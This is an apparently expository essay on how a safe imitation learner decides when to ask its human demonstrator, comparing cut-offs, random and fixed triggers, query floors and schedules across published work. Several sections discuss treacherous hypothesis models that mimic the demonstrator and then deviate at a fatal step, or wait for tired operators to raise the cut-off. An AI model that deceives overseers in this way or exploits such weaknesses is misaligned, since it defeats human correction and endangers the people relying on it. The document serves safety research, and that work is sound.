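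The margin rule saves queries when the top models disagree but one action has a clear lead. Suppose models with a combined weight of 0.4 favour one action and models with a combined weight of 0.1 favour the other. If the models are deterministic and the top set includes some from each side, the top-set rule is certain to query. The margin rule acts without querying, because treacherous models weighing at most 10⁻⁶ could not have produced a lead of 0.3.

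But the true model might be among the 0.1. Kosoy deals with this by assuming that a predictor built only from models that aren't malign is safe even when it is mistaken, which she found plausible but wanted to see justified. She also assumed that handing a decision to the human never turns a safe course into an unsafe one, and said that people should question this. Her guarantee therefore differs from the theorems about α, because it allows the imitator to depart from its demonstrator as long as the departures are mistakes that aren't malign.

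In his reply, Christiano also expected the number of queries to grow as the square of m/w if the demonstrator is partly random, which would turn 1,000 queries into a million. He thought efficient learning algorithms would tend to run one hypothesis at a time. If so, running all the contending hypotheses together would also multiply the computation for each prediction by m/w.

### Is the ratio small?

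The margin rule depends on m/w, and the thread contains a long dispute about its size. Christiano worries that an honest model may take more bits to specify than an effective treacherous one. If models run to a trillion bits, he wouldn't be surprised by a difference of 100 bits. Each extra bit halves the prior weight, so 100 extra bits would make the ratio 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

Cohen's best guess was that the difference goes the other way. A treacherous model has to work out what the demonstrator would do and also decide when to deviate. Removing the second part should leave a shorter program that predicts honestly. Christiano answered that a part isn't always shorter than the whole. The shortest way to simulate a human may be a program that generates another program and runs it, in which case the human simulation is a component of something shorter than itself.

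Cohen also pointed out that the number of queries grows with the number of separate treacherous models, not with weight alone. A single treacherous model takes only one query to interrupt, even if it has a thousand times the weight of the true model. Christiano replied, in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, that if one treacherous model is 100 bits shorter than the honest one, then about 2¹⁰⁰ treacherous models are at least as short as the honest one, because the short one can be padded with useless bits. Cohen wasn't sure that the padding could be added without overhead.

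They also disagreed about when treacherous models would err. Cohen expected many of them to err at the same few valuable moments, so that one query would catch a whole batch. Spreading out their errors would exhaust the human's patience, but he thought no individual model would gain from contributing to that. Christiano thought competent models would avoid moments when they were likely to be caught. If people will answer only a billion queries and there are a billion such models, he argued, the damage is at least as bad as the billionth-best opportunity allows. They disagreed partly because Cohen cared about the long-run percentage of steps with a query, while Christiano cared about the total number of queries.

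Kosoy at first thought the ratio could be large only if the imitator's data actually came from a simulation run by someone trying to influence its predictions, in which case AI risk would be a minor concern by comparison. She later withdrew this and agreed with Christiano that a false hypothesis of that kind could explain the data very concisely. She then sketched a prior intended to remove this advantage. It allows every model a generous length for the part that connects its physics to the imitator's observations, so a false hypothesis gains nothing by shortening that part. Christiano found this line of work frightening because a small difference between the prior people write down and the right one might be enough for an attacker to exploit.

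Nobody in the thread had data, and their positions on the ratio ranged from below 1 to above 2¹⁰⁰. Kosoy's concession removed one of the better reasons for optimism. A designer who adopts the margin rule must guess m, and that guess determines whether the demonstrator gets a thousand queries or more than anyone could answer.

### Experiments that vary the cut-off

The most direct evidence on different values of α comes from the exploding-bandit experiment by Bengio and colleagues, which tests their action filter on an agent with ten options. Each episode lasts at most 25 steps. The agent prefers options it expects to give high rewards, but a reward above a certain limit sets off an explosion, so the options with the highest rewards are also the dangerous ones. If the filter forbids all ten, the episode stops.

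With α close to 1, the filter rarely rejected anything and the agent often died. The agent also collected more reward, up to a point, but when the filter allowed a 10% risk per action, early deaths became so common that reward began to fall. With α close to 0, the filter rejected almost everything, and both deaths and rewards were low. For values in between, the filter performed much like a simpler one that averages the risk over all the models, though sometimes with more deaths and less reward.

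That last result is a problem for anyone hoping to use a moderate α. The true model's prior weight in this experiment was about 1/1,024, so the guarantee doesn't apply when α is above roughly 0.001. A designer who picks a middling value based on average performance may end up with a top set that has no guarantee and does no better than plain averaging.

The experiment doesn't measure query load, because its agent has no demonstrator to ask. A veto is only loosely like a query. Where this agent had to stop, an imitator would have asked, and each answer would have shrunk the top set and made later vetoes rarer. Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour as a possible remedy for overcaution.

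More recent work doesn't fill the gap. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) also calls its filter's threshold α, but that threshold limits how far a prediction may raise the log-odds of harm compared with abstaining, so values chosen for it don't help in choosing a cut-off on model weights. The paper does keep the threshold for a single prediction separate from the limit on risk over the whole deployment, which is a useful idea to borrow.

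*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) is closer to the imitator's situation. Its agent can't reset, may never see the same state twice, and can ask a mentor at any step. The goal is for the total number of queries to grow more slowly than the number of steps, T. That is useful to know for the long run, but it doesn't predict how many queries to expect over a given number of steps. For example, a total of T^0.9 queries would meet the goal, but after a million steps the agent would still have asked on about a quarter of them.

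### A working procedure

In the absence of a usable formula, a designer can set α from the safety requirement and find the query load by simulation.

1. **Estimate w.** If all the models have equal weight, w is 1 divided by their number. Otherwise Cohen and colleagues say they can offer no general guidance, since the answer depends entirely on the prior. A designer who believes the prior can use it directly: the combined weight of all models lighter than some value x is the probability that the true model is lighter than x. Find the x at which that combined weight is, say, 0.1%, use x as w, and add the 0.1% to the accepted chance of failure. It is better to guess low, because guessing high weakens the guarantee, while a guess ten times too low costs only about ten extra queries for each distinction as coarse as 2/3 against 1/3.

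2. **Begin with N consecutive queries.** This is the period of demonstrator-only action that Cohen and colleagues propose for raising w. It often costs little, because an ignorant imitator queries on nearly every decision anyway. In the travel-agent run, the heaviest model went from 1/531,441 of the weight to about 80% by step 1,000. After the N queries, estimate w again from the posterior weights, in the same way as before. A good N is one after which further answers barely move the weights. Models that will err only later come through this stage untouched, so their share of the weight has to come from judgement.

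3. **Choose the accepted chance of failure, δ.** It applies to the imitator's whole working life, which makes it easier to reason about than a risk per action. In the bandit experiment, a 10% risk on every action would have meant a 93% chance of an explosion within 25 steps.

4. **Set α to δw, with the new w.** If the opening queries raised w to 0.1 and δ is 1%, α is 0.001. Cohen remarked in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that α requires only this one guess about the prior weight of the truth, and no separate guess about how likely the demonstrator is to fall into each possible trap.

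5. **Simulate the query load.** Draw a model at random according to the weights, let it play the demonstrator, run the imitator for the planned number of decisions and count the queries. Repeat with other draws. Plan for the upper end of the results: with a mean of 487 and a spread of 53, allowing for 600 queries would be sensible. Then make the test harder by adding models that copy the drawn demonstrator except on one late decision each. If the models are deterministic, each addition can cost a whole query, and the results show how quickly the load climbs from the easy case towards the hard one.

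6. **Revise the collection of models before revising α.** If the load is too high, accepting ten times the chance of failure saves only about ten queries per coarse distinction. Merging models that differ by a percentage point or two can save tens of thousands. The merged collection may then contain only an approximation to the demonstrator, which the theorems don't cover, so the designer should merge only where the difference is harmless. All of this belongs before deployment. As Cohen observed, a treacherous model's best hope is that the operators quietly raise α after the billionth query.

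## Asking at random or asking above a fixed line

The imitator of Cohen and colleagues computes θ and then queries at random with that probability, so a θ of 0.2 leads to a query one time in five. A designer could instead choose a fixed line, c, and have the imitator query whenever θ is above c and act on its own otherwise. The lowest probabilities add up to only 1 − θ, so when this imitator acts on its own, it has to divide each of them by 1 − θ to make them sum to 1.

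In the two-model example, θ is 1/3 and each action has a lowest probability of 1/3. With c at 0.4, the imitator never queries and picks A half the time. If Model 1 is true, the demonstrator would pick A two-thirds of the time, so the imitator's probability of picking A stays 1/6 too low. With c at 0.3, the imitator queries at every step, so the demonstrator makes every choice until one of the models drops out, which takes ten or eleven queries on average. The random trigger takes the same number of queries but spreads them over about thirty steps, during which A is picked with probability 5/9.

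Above the line, then, a fixed trigger matches the demonstrator better than a random one does. Its problems are all below the line.

### Below the line

When θ is below c, the imitator gets no answers to learn from, so its posterior doesn't change, and θ is still below c the next time the same situation comes up. A different situation might raise θ above c and produce an answer that happens to separate the same models, but this isn't guaranteed.

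Suppose the demonstrator is a plant operator who runs a safety check on 1% of steps, chosen at random, and otherwise carries on. One model predicts this correctly, and another predicts that the operator never checks. The lowest probabilities from the two models are 0 for checking and 0.99 for carrying on, so θ is 0.01. If the threshold c is also 0.01, the imitator acts without asking, and rescaling turns the 0.99 into 1. The imitator therefore never runs a check, whereas the operator would go 1,000 steps without one only about once in 23,000 attempts.

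No event can grow by more than this for the same c and the same number of steps. While the true model is in the top set, each lowest probability is at most the demonstrator's own, so dividing by 1 − θ makes an action at most 1/(1 − θ) times as likely. Below the line, that is at most 1/(1 − c). Over T steps these factors multiply:

probability with the imitator ≤ (1/(1 − c))^T × probability with the demonstrator

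For c = 0.01 and T = 1,000 the factor is about 23,000, enough to raise an event's probability from one in a million to 2.3%. The KL divergence between histories can grow by about 0.01 per step for as long as the imitator runs, so the average divergence per step need not go to zero.

An action the demonstrator would never take has a lowest probability of 0, and rescaling keeps it at 0. The plant example goes wrong because one plausible model leaves out a rare precaution, so the precaution also gets probability 0.

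The random trigger does hardly any better in the first 1,000 steps. Its limit per step is 1 + θ instead of 1/(1 − θ), and 1.01 to the power of 1,000 is still about 21,000. In the plant, the imitator queries once every 100 steps and the operator answers one query in 100 with a check, so the first check takes 10,000 steps on average. The chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one is roughly 90%. After the first check, the rival's weight falls to zero and the imitator runs checks 1% of the time by itself, which never happens with the fixed line.

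The advantage of the random trigger is that the imitator eventually learns, whereas a designer who uses a fixed line must know how long the imitator will run. To keep the factor below 2 over T steps, c must be below about 0.69/T, which is 0.0007 for 1,000 steps and less than one in a million for a million steps. No positive c works for an imitator that runs indefinitely.

### What a fixed line saves

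A fixed line avoids queries about trivial doubts. With α at 10⁻¹⁴, an imitator that asks at random needs about 40,300 queries to settle whether A has a probability of 51% or 49%. An imitator with a fixed line at c = 0.05 makes no queries and picks A half the time, which is one percentage point off the true probability. If A and B are two ways of signing an email, the 40,300 queries would waste the demonstrator's time.

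θ measures how much the plausible models disagree, not how much is at stake. The missing safety check had a θ of 0.01, and the choice of signature has a θ of 0.02. If the line is high enough that the imitator doesn't ask about the signature, it won't ask about the safety check either.

A fixed trigger is also easier to test. The same history and weights always lead to the same decision, so a tester can replay a recorded run and find exactly which steps would have triggered a query. The imitator also eventually stops querying. The proof of the theorem on limited querying shows that the expected sum, over all steps, of the query probability times θ² is at most s. With a fixed line, this is the sum of θ² over the steps where the imitator queries, and each of those steps contributes at least c². The expected number of queries over all time is therefore at most s/c². Because s is enormous, this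 bound doesn't predict how many queries to expect in practice, but the random trigger has no finite bound of this kind unless the models are deterministic.

The timing may matter more to the people answering. With c at 0.01, the imitator with the 51% and 49% models needs the same 40,300 answers, but it asks for them in its first 40,300 decisions instead of asking at one decision in fifty. An employer can schedule staff for that block. Cohen and colleagues describe a robotics method by Hoque and others that uses two lines. Querying starts when the estimated error rises above the upper line and continues until it falls below the lower one. This takes more queries in total but interrupts the human less often.

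But the query load is very sensitive to where the line is. If θ is 0.02, raising c from 0.019 to 0.021 changes the imitator from always querying to never querying. The random trigger would make about 20 queries in 1,000 such decisions, give or take four or five, and it has no setting to choose.

One compromise is for the imitator to always query when its uncertainty is above c and to query with probability θ when it is below. The demonstrator then handles every step with serious uncertainty, and the imitator still gets some data from the other steps.

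### Doubt that has wrongly disappeared

Neither trigger helps when θ is zero but should be positive. In the two-model example with α at 0.1, this happens if an unlucky run of B's removes Model 1 even though it is true. The imitator then picks A a third of the time instead of two thirds, and random asking can't correct the error because the probability of a query is zero. The same happens in a larger collection if the true model has dropped out and all the remaining models agree.

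The remedy is a random query floor, a minimum query probability f that applies however certain the imitator is. When θ is below f, the imitator queries with probability f and scales down its own action probabilities so that the total stays at 1. The demonstrator then chooses the action more often, so the floor doesn't weaken the 1 + θ limit.

A floor works because Bayes' rule updates the weight of every model, including models outside the top set. In the example, Model 1 drops out with a weight of 1/17. Its weight rises back to 1/9, above the cut-off, once the new answers include one more A than B. Since the demonstrator picks A two times in three, this takes three queries on average, or 300 steps with a 1% floor. θ then returns to 1/3 and ordinary querying resumes. Model 1 may drop out again, but the floor will keep bringing it back until the evidence in its favour is overwhelming. For the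 51% and 49% models, getting one more A than B takes 50 queries on average, or about 5,000 steps with the same floor.

Giving the imitator a minimum probability of asking when it is below the fixed line also lets the posterior update again. With a 1% minimum, the imitator in the plant would ask about once every 100 steps, as it does with the random trigger, and would expose the rival model in about the same time.

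A floor on the query probability permanently takes up some of the human's time. At one decision a second, a 1% floor means 864 queries a day. In the travel-agent simulation, a client wanted a restaurant on about 12,300 of the 32,768 steps, so a 1% floor on those steps would have added at most about 123 queries to the 487. In a run ten times as long, it could have added 1,230, while the ordinary queries would hardly have increased. Unless the floor shrinks over time, it eventually accounts for nearly all the queries.

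A floor is also slow to catch rare errors. If the imitator errs only in a situation that comes up once in 1,000 steps, a 1% floor takes 100,000 steps on average to produce the first query there. It gives almost no protection against a model that copies the demonstrator faithfully until one fatal step, because 99 times in 100 it triggers no query at that step. A floor can correct repeated errors, and the same queries can also measure how often the imitator is wrong.

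### Other random rules

*Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2005) studies an online prediction problem in which a forecaster guesses the next element of a sequence with the help of several advisers. The forecaster sees the true value only by asking for it, and can't ask often. It asks at random, with a fixed probability that doesn't depend on how confident it is.

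The forecaster asks at random because it has to cope with any sequence, including one designed by an adversary. An adversary who could work out which rounds would go unchecked could save all the surprises for those rounds. Asking at random also makes it easy to estimate the losses the forecaster doesn't see. If it asks 1% of the time and counts each observed loss 100 times, the total is right on average.

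The forecaster's average loss can end up no worse than that of the best single adviser even if the number of queries grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds, n. In the conference version, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2004) give a sufficient query rate of order (ln n)(ln ln n)²/n per round. That is about 95 queries over a million rounds, ignoring constant factors.

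Average loss is a weak standard for an imitator that must avoid disasters, because a few terrible rounds in a million barely change it. The forecaster also predicts before it asks, so an answer can improve only later predictions.

In *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, Castro, Hellström and van Erven describe a forecaster that adjusts how often it asks to suit the problem. In the worst case, it asks often enough to do as well as theory allows. If one adviser is better than the rest by a clear gap Δ, it needs on the order of √n/Δ² labels over n rounds. With a gap of 0.1, that is about 100,000 labels in a million rounds, again ignoring constant factors. This is far more than 95 labels, but the aim is also harder, since the forecaster has to match the best achievable rate, not just eventually catch up with the best adviser.

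The rule in Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Zaniboni (2006), in *Worst-Case Analysis of Selective Sampling for Linear Classification*, does depend on confidence. A linear classifier adds up weighted features and predicts one class if the sum is positive and the other if it is negative. The size of the sum, the margin, serves as a measure of confidence. The classifier then asks for the true label with probability

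b/(b + |margin|)

where b is a positive number that the designer chooses. At a margin of zero it always asks. At a margin of b it asks half the time, at 9b one time in ten, and at 99b one time in a hundred.

The probability of asking falls as the classifier becomes more confident, but it never reaches zero. If the classifier is wrong with a margin of 2b, the random rule exposes the mistake one time in three, while a fixed rule that asks only when the margin is below b always misses it. The formula also makes hidden mistakes easy to account for. The chance of seeing a mistake is b / (b + |margin|), so weighting each discovered mistake by b + |margin| counts confident and hesitant mistakes equally on average.

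Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Zaniboni prove that their classifiers can be as accurate on average as ones that receive every label. In their experiments on real text, the classifiers tended to do as well as the fully supervised versions while using substantially fewer labels. But the result concerns the number of mistakes, and a few mistakes are acceptable in text classification.

### Asking because the mentor might do better

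Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use a random trigger to decide when a reward-seeking agent defers to its mentor. The agent has models of both the world and the mentor. It ranks the world models by posterior weight and keeps adding them, heaviest first, until their combined weight exceeds a share β of the total. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a β of 0.8 keeps two models and a β of 0.95 keeps all three. The agent then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across the world models it kept.

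To decide whether to query, it goes through these steps:

1. It draws one world model and one mentor model at random, according to their posterior weights.
2. It calculates the value of following that mentor in that world, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. It adds a random positive amount of noise to the worst-case value of its own plan.
4. It queries if the mentor's value is still higher. It also queries whenever the worst-case value of its own plan is zero.

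Cohen and Hutter suggest, as one option, drawing the noise uniformly between 0 and 2. If the sampled mentor is estimated to earn 0.7 and the agent's own plan 0.5, the agent then queries with probability 10%. The noise must be able to come arbitrarily close to zero. If it were never less than 0.1, the agent could stop querying forever even though the mentor would earn 0.1 more, and the problem of the frozen posterior would return.

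The safety result relies on the last condition in step 4, which is a deterministic trigger. A world model might match the true world until some event that has never happened before, then predict zero reward forever. While the agent keeps that model, any plan that immediately causes the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent will choose another plan or, if every plan's worst-case value is zero, ask the mentor. The probability that the agent's own action ever causes the event for the first time is at most (1 − β) divided by that model's prior weight. So 1 − β has much the same effect here as α has for the imitator.

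Cohen and Hutter prove that the query probability goes to zero, but they give no rate, so a designer can't tell from the proof whether querying will fade in a week or a century. They note that nobody had found finite performance bounds for agents in environments this general, apart from bounds on prediction error.

The rule is also unsuitable for an imitator meant to match its demonstrator. Suppose the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 and tails a reward of 1/2. For any value of β, the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half, so an observer testing for a biased coin is certain to notice eventually. The agent stops asking once it expects to do at least as well as the mentor, which may be long before it acts like the mentor.

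### When a deterministic trigger is safe

If every model of the demonstrator is deterministic, θ is always 0 or 1, and a fixed line anywhere between the two gives the same behaviour as a random draw. This condition rarely holds for human demonstrators, because few people are that consistent.

*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, by Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, allows for an inconsistent expert and still uses a deterministic trigger, but it changes the goal. The learner tries to take the action the expert is most likely to choose, rather than reproduce how often the expert chooses each action.

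With two actions, a single number between −1 and 1 can describe the expert: the probability of one action minus the probability of the other. For example, 0.3 means 65% against 35%. The learner estimates this number and calculates Δ, the furthest that any function still compatible with the expert's answers could be from the estimate in the present situation. It queries the expert when the absolute value of its estimate is at most Δ.

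Suppose the estimate is 0.3. If Δ is 0.2, the true value is between 0.1 and 0.5, so the expert must favour the first action and the learner doesn't need to ask. If Δ is 0.4, the true value could be as low as −0.1, so the learner queries. As long as the true value is within Δ of the estimate, the learner can't pick the wrong action on a step without a query. A frozen posterior does no harm on those steps, because more data would only confirm the choice. Unlike an arbitrary c, Δ is calculated from the evidence and shrinks as answers come in.

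Let T_ε be the number of rounds in which the expert's preference is weak, with a margin of ε or less between the two likeliest actions. Let R be the bound on the accumulated error of the regression method that produces the estimates. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, Sekhari and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

extra mistakes ≤ εT_ε + R/ε

queries ≤ T_ε + R × E/ε²

for whichever ε gives the best bound. E is the eluder dimension. Roughly, it is the length of the longest run of situations in which some function could agree closely with the truth on all the earlier ones and still be clearly wrong on the next.

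For 1,000 candidate functions and an expert whose margin is always above 0.2, R is about 7 and E is at most 999, so the formulas give about 35 extra mistakes and up to 170,000 queries. Only the number of queries depends on E, and randomizing can't remove that dependence in general. Sekhari and colleagues construct a class of problems in which any algorithm that makes fewer than √T queries in T rounds must make at least √T extra mistakes in some case. For a million rounds, √T is 1,000.

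They extend the rule to imitation over episodes of H steps. The weak preferences now count only in situations that the expert's preferred actions would lead to. This improves on earlier guarantees, which also needed the expert to be confident in the strange places a bad learner ends up, where a human driver may have no clear idea what to do. Sekhari and colleagues also show why such a learner should be able to ask. In some problems, learning from a noisy expert's recorded demonstrations takes on the order of 2^H of them, or about a billion for 30 steps.

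In their algorithm, the learner acts first and asks afterwards, so the bound has to allow for mistakes on steps where it asks. If the learner instead let the demonstrator decide on those steps, any mistakes there would be the demonstrator's.

The change of goal matters because the learner no longer reproduces the demonstrator's less likely choices. A travel client who wants vegetarian options two nights in three would get them every night, since that is the demonstrator's likelier choice. After twelve recommendations, "always vegetarian" fits the record more than 100 times better than the client's own taste does, and the client quits. In the plant, the likeliest action at every step is to carry on, so this learner would never run a safety check, even with perfect knowledge of the operator. This kind of deterministic trigger is safe only where the demonstrator's less likely choices are noise.

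It also depends on the true function being among the candidates and on Δ being large enough. Sekhari and colleagues say their algorithm is computationally inefficient for general classes of functions. They tested a version on Cart Pole, a simulation in which the learner balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right. With a single expert, this version learned more slowly per round of training than a method that asks at every step, but it made far fewer queries. It used a small neural network and a penalty in place of the strict limit in the definition of Δ. A penalty weight of 1 mostly gave poor results, while results varied little among larger weights.

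When the pole falls, only one episode is lost. The robotics systems with fixed thresholds that Cohen and colleagues review also worked well, and all of them ran in environments that restart. Without restarts, an imitator whose Δ is too small will act on a wrong choice and never ask about it again. Even a carefully derived deterministic trigger therefore needs a minimum probability of asking at random, unless there is good reason to trust its uncertainty estimate.

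## Keeping the setting fixed or changing it over time

A designer can change three settings while the imitator runs: the model cut-off α, an uncertainty threshold, and a random query floor. A smaller α or a lower threshold makes the imitator query more, while a smaller floor makes it query less. Decaying a setting can therefore make the imitator more or less cautious, depending on the setting.

### Leaving α alone

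Queries become rarer even with α constant, as the models in the top set come to agree. A longer run doesn't require a smaller α, because α/w limits the chance of ever losing the true model, however many decisions the imitator makes. If α instead set a risk per step, a designer planning ten times as many steps would have to cut it tenfold.

Cohen and colleagues state their theorems for a constant α, but their argument also covers an α that varies. If the true model's weight never falls below the largest value α takes, the model is never excluded. The probability that it is ever excluded is therefore at most the largest α divided by w, the model's prior weight. With w = 0.01, setting α to 0.01 for one hour raises this bound to 1, which leaves no guarantee for the year even if α is 0.0001 the rest of the time.

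The smallest α used determines the query bound. A smaller α keeps every model that a larger one would keep, so for the same history, θ is never higher than it would be under the smallest α. A designer who varies α therefore gets the weaker safety guarantee, from the largest value, and the weaker query bound, from the smallest.

Lowering α can still bring back a true model that dropped out of the top set early. In the two-model example with α at 0.1, Model 1 drops out when its weight reaches 1/17. If the designer then lowers α to 0.05, Model 1 returns to the top set at once, even without a floor, and θ goes back to 1/3. If α shrinks towards zero over an endless run, the true model is certain to be in the top set from some point on. The share of queries still tends to zero as long as α shrinks more slowly than t^(−1/3), where t is the step number. But lowering α can't undo what the imitator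 did while the true model was missing, so without resets it is better to start with the small value.

### Why raising α is dangerous

In practice, operators are under pressure to raise α because people get tired of answering queries. In the thread under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen considers what a treacherous model could do. If α is low enough to keep an honest model in the top set for good, any error the treacherous model makes triggers a query and achieves nothing. It could instead shift a little probability between actions the demonstrator might have taken anyway, or wait in case other treacherous models err first, the queries pile up, and the operators quietly raise α.

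Cohen adds that the models can infer how low α is, since everything they learn about the demonstrator comes from queries. Waiting therefore helps only if the operators change the setting.

Christiano's hard case, in which the wrong models err one at a time except on a single fatal decision, shows how much operators could lose by raising α partway through. With a million models and α at 10⁻⁸, the top set holds every surviving model and the imitator always asks. After 500,000 queries, the operators raise α to 0.001. The top set now holds only 1,000 of the 500,000 survivors, so the true model has a 1 in 500 chance of being in it. Queries become 500 times rarer, and the change looks like a success. But the imitator now has a 499 in 500 chance of taking the catastrophic action without asking when it reaches the fatal decision.

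Evidence that raises the true model's weight would justify a higher α, because once that weight has grown to w′, the chance of losing the true model from then on is at most the new α divided by w′. But the operators don't know which model is true, and a treacherous model that has matched every answer so far has gained weight at the same rate. In the example, half a million answers only doubled the true model's weight, which justified doubling α, but the operators multiplied it by 100,000.

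Cohen doubted that any treacherous model would err early just to wear the operators down. Another participant replied that such a model might rather see a different treacherous model take control than have the experiment shut down. The answer in the thread was that most such models would see little value in a world run by a random rival. Nobody could test this, but a designer can leave it unsettled by deciding before deployment what evidence would justify raising α, and by handling an excessive load by giving the imitator fewer decisions.

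### Letting a random query floor shrink

A constant floor keeps producing queries forever, which is a reason to let it shrink. The table counts only the queries the floor itself would produce over a million steps. The last column gives the median wait for the next query after step 500,000.

| Floor at step t | Queries in a million steps | Queries in the second half | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
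| 1% | 10,000 | 5,000 | 69 steps |
| 1/√t | 2,000 | 590 | 490 steps |
| 1/t | 14 | 0.7 | 500,000 steps |
| 1/t² | 1.6 | 0.000001 | almost certainly no further query |

If queries come only from the 1/t² floor, the imitator always queries at step 1 and then has a 50% chance of never querying again. After step 100, the chance of any further query is about 1%, so an error that begins later will probably stay hidden. Queries continue forever only if the floor's values sum to infinity. A 1/t floor meets this condition, but the gaps between its queries grow in proportion to the time elapsed.

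One answer is often not enough. In the two-model example, Model 1 needs three answers on average to return, which takes about 300 steps with the 1% floor. Starting from step 500,000, it takes about 2,100 steps with a query probability of 1/√t and more than nine million with 1/t. If the demonstrator is stable, 1/√t is a reasonable compromise. It is higher than 1% for the first 10,000 steps, when the imitator knows least, and leads to a fifth as many queries over a million steps.

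The rule that lets the expert act with a shrinking probability β comes from DAgger, an imitation learning method that Ross and co-authors published in 2011. If β starts at 1 and halves each round, the expert controls only two rounds' worth of steps in total, however long training lasts. Used as a query floor, that schedule would fail in the same way as 1/t². It does little harm in DAgger because β determines who acts, and the expert labels the situations the learner meets either way.

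### Choosing the settings from the length of the run

Plaut and colleagues keep their settings constant during a run but calculate them from the horizon T, the number of steps the agent will take. At each step, the agent's payoff is its chance of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The product of these payoffs is the agent's chance of completing the whole run without catastrophe. The mentor follows a fixed deterministic policy. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of completing the run without catastrophe minus the agent's chance. Plaut and colleagues want the total regret to go to zero as T grows. The agent never sees the payoffs and learns only from queries.

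They assume that experience carries over between similar inputs, meaning that an agent that copies what the mentor would do at an input a distance r away loses at most L × r in payoff, for some constant L. Their impossibility result holds even under this assumption. If an algorithm's share of queries goes to zero, its worst-case regret goes to 1.

Their proof divides the inputs, numbers between 0 and 1, into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and an answer about one section gives the agent no information about the others. With a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 queries and L = 1, the queries reach at most a tenth of the sections, and elsewhere the agent guesses wrong half the time. A wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but the agent makes 450,000 of them. Its chance of getting through all the steps safely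 is about 1 in 80,000, while the mentor's is 100%.

Plaut and colleagues' exception for learnable mentors requires a known class of policies that isn't too flexible. One measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, d, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of actions. With this measure, they also assume that no region of inputs is more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution. They don't need that assumption when they use a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension.

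For two actions and inputs with n dimensions, the algorithm works like this:

1. Replace the class with a finite list of policies that approximates it, and give each policy a weight of 1.
2. At every step, query the mentor with probability p = 1/√(εT). After an answer, reduce the weight of each policy that predicted the wrong action.
3. If the coin flip produces no query, draw a policy at random according to the weights and see which action it proposes.
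4. Find the nearest recorded input at which the mentor took that action. If it is more than ε^(1/n) away, query the mentor and record the input and the answer. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

The coin flips limit the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the cost of each. With D for the greatest distance between two inputs, and leaving out constant factors, the bounds are

regret ≤ (dL/σ) × T × ε^(1+1/n) × log(1/ε) × log T

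queries ≤ √(T/ε) + (d/σ) × T × ε × log(1/ε) × log T + Dⁿ/ε

Plaut and colleagues set ε = T^(−2n/(2n+1)). Logarithms aside, the regret then shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the queries grow as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

For n = 1 and a million steps, ε is 0.0001 and p is 0.1, so the coin flips produce about 100,000 queries. If d, σ and D are all 1, the other two terms add about 12,700 and 10,000. In the regret bound, the power of T contributes 0.01, but the two logarithms multiply that by 127, so with L = 1 the bound is above 1 and too large to be informative. At a trillion steps, p is 0.01 and the regret bound is about 0.05.

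More dimensions make everything harder. These are the settings for a million steps:

| Dimensions n | Coin-flip probability p | Distance threshold | Regret bound without logarithms or constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.52 |

With ten dimensions, p doesn't fall to 0.1 until the horizon reaches 10⁴² steps. A description of a real situation could easily have more than ten dimensions, so the formulas are more useful for understanding how the settings depend on one another than for choosing their values.

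The regret goes to zero as the planned run gets longer, not as a particular run goes on. With n = 1, an agent planned for 1,000 steps uses a p of 0.32 and a distance threshold of 0.01. One planned for a million steps uses 0.1 and 0.0001 from its first step. It queries at random less often but tolerates much less unfamiliarity, because small risks have longer to add up.

### When actions change what comes next

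In the setting above, the agent and the mentor face the same sequence of inputs. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the approach to Markov decision processes, where each action affects which state comes next and some moves are irreversible. Regret now compares the reward the agent collects on its own path with the reward the mentor would have collected on its path, so acting well in a permanently bad state does not make up for having entered it.

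The proof converts one problem into another in three stages. It starts from any algorithm that predicts well when it sees every answer, and has that algorithm query at random with probability k/T. It then adds the distance check, which keeps the total risk of catastrophe low. Finally, without changing the algorithm further, it shows that the loss of reward is at most T + 1 times the bound on that risk.

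The settings are k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and a distance threshold of T^(−1/(n+1)). For n = 1 and a million steps, the coin-flip probability p is 3.2% and the threshold is 0.001. The coin flips produce about 32,000 queries, compared with 100,000 in the earlier design. Fewer queries are needed because the bound on mistakes grows as 1/p instead of 1/p². However, the regret bound for catastrophe shrinks more slowly, as T^(−1/4) instead of T^(−1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors.

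Plaut and his co-authors say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. In high dimensions the number of queries grows almost as fast as T, and with ten dimensions the coin flips alone would produce about 530,000 queries in a million steps. They suggest starting the agent with a set of recorded demonstrations so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space by asking. The algorithm also needs exact distances between states, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations.

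### A threshold that falls as the run goes on

Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Orabona (2009), in *Robust Bounds for Classification via Selective Sampling*, use a threshold that depends on the current step, so nobody has to know the horizon. Their learner predicts one of two labels from d numerical features. It calculates a score, r, for how poorly its earlier queries cover the present example, and asks for the label when

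r > t^(−κ)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. If the learner has had m answers about exactly this example and none about anything related, r is 1/(m + 2). With κ = 1/2, it then asks whenever m + 2 is less than √t. If the same example keeps coming up, it collects about 100 answers in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million. For d unrelated examples the total is about d × T^κ, which matches the proved bound apart from a logarithm.

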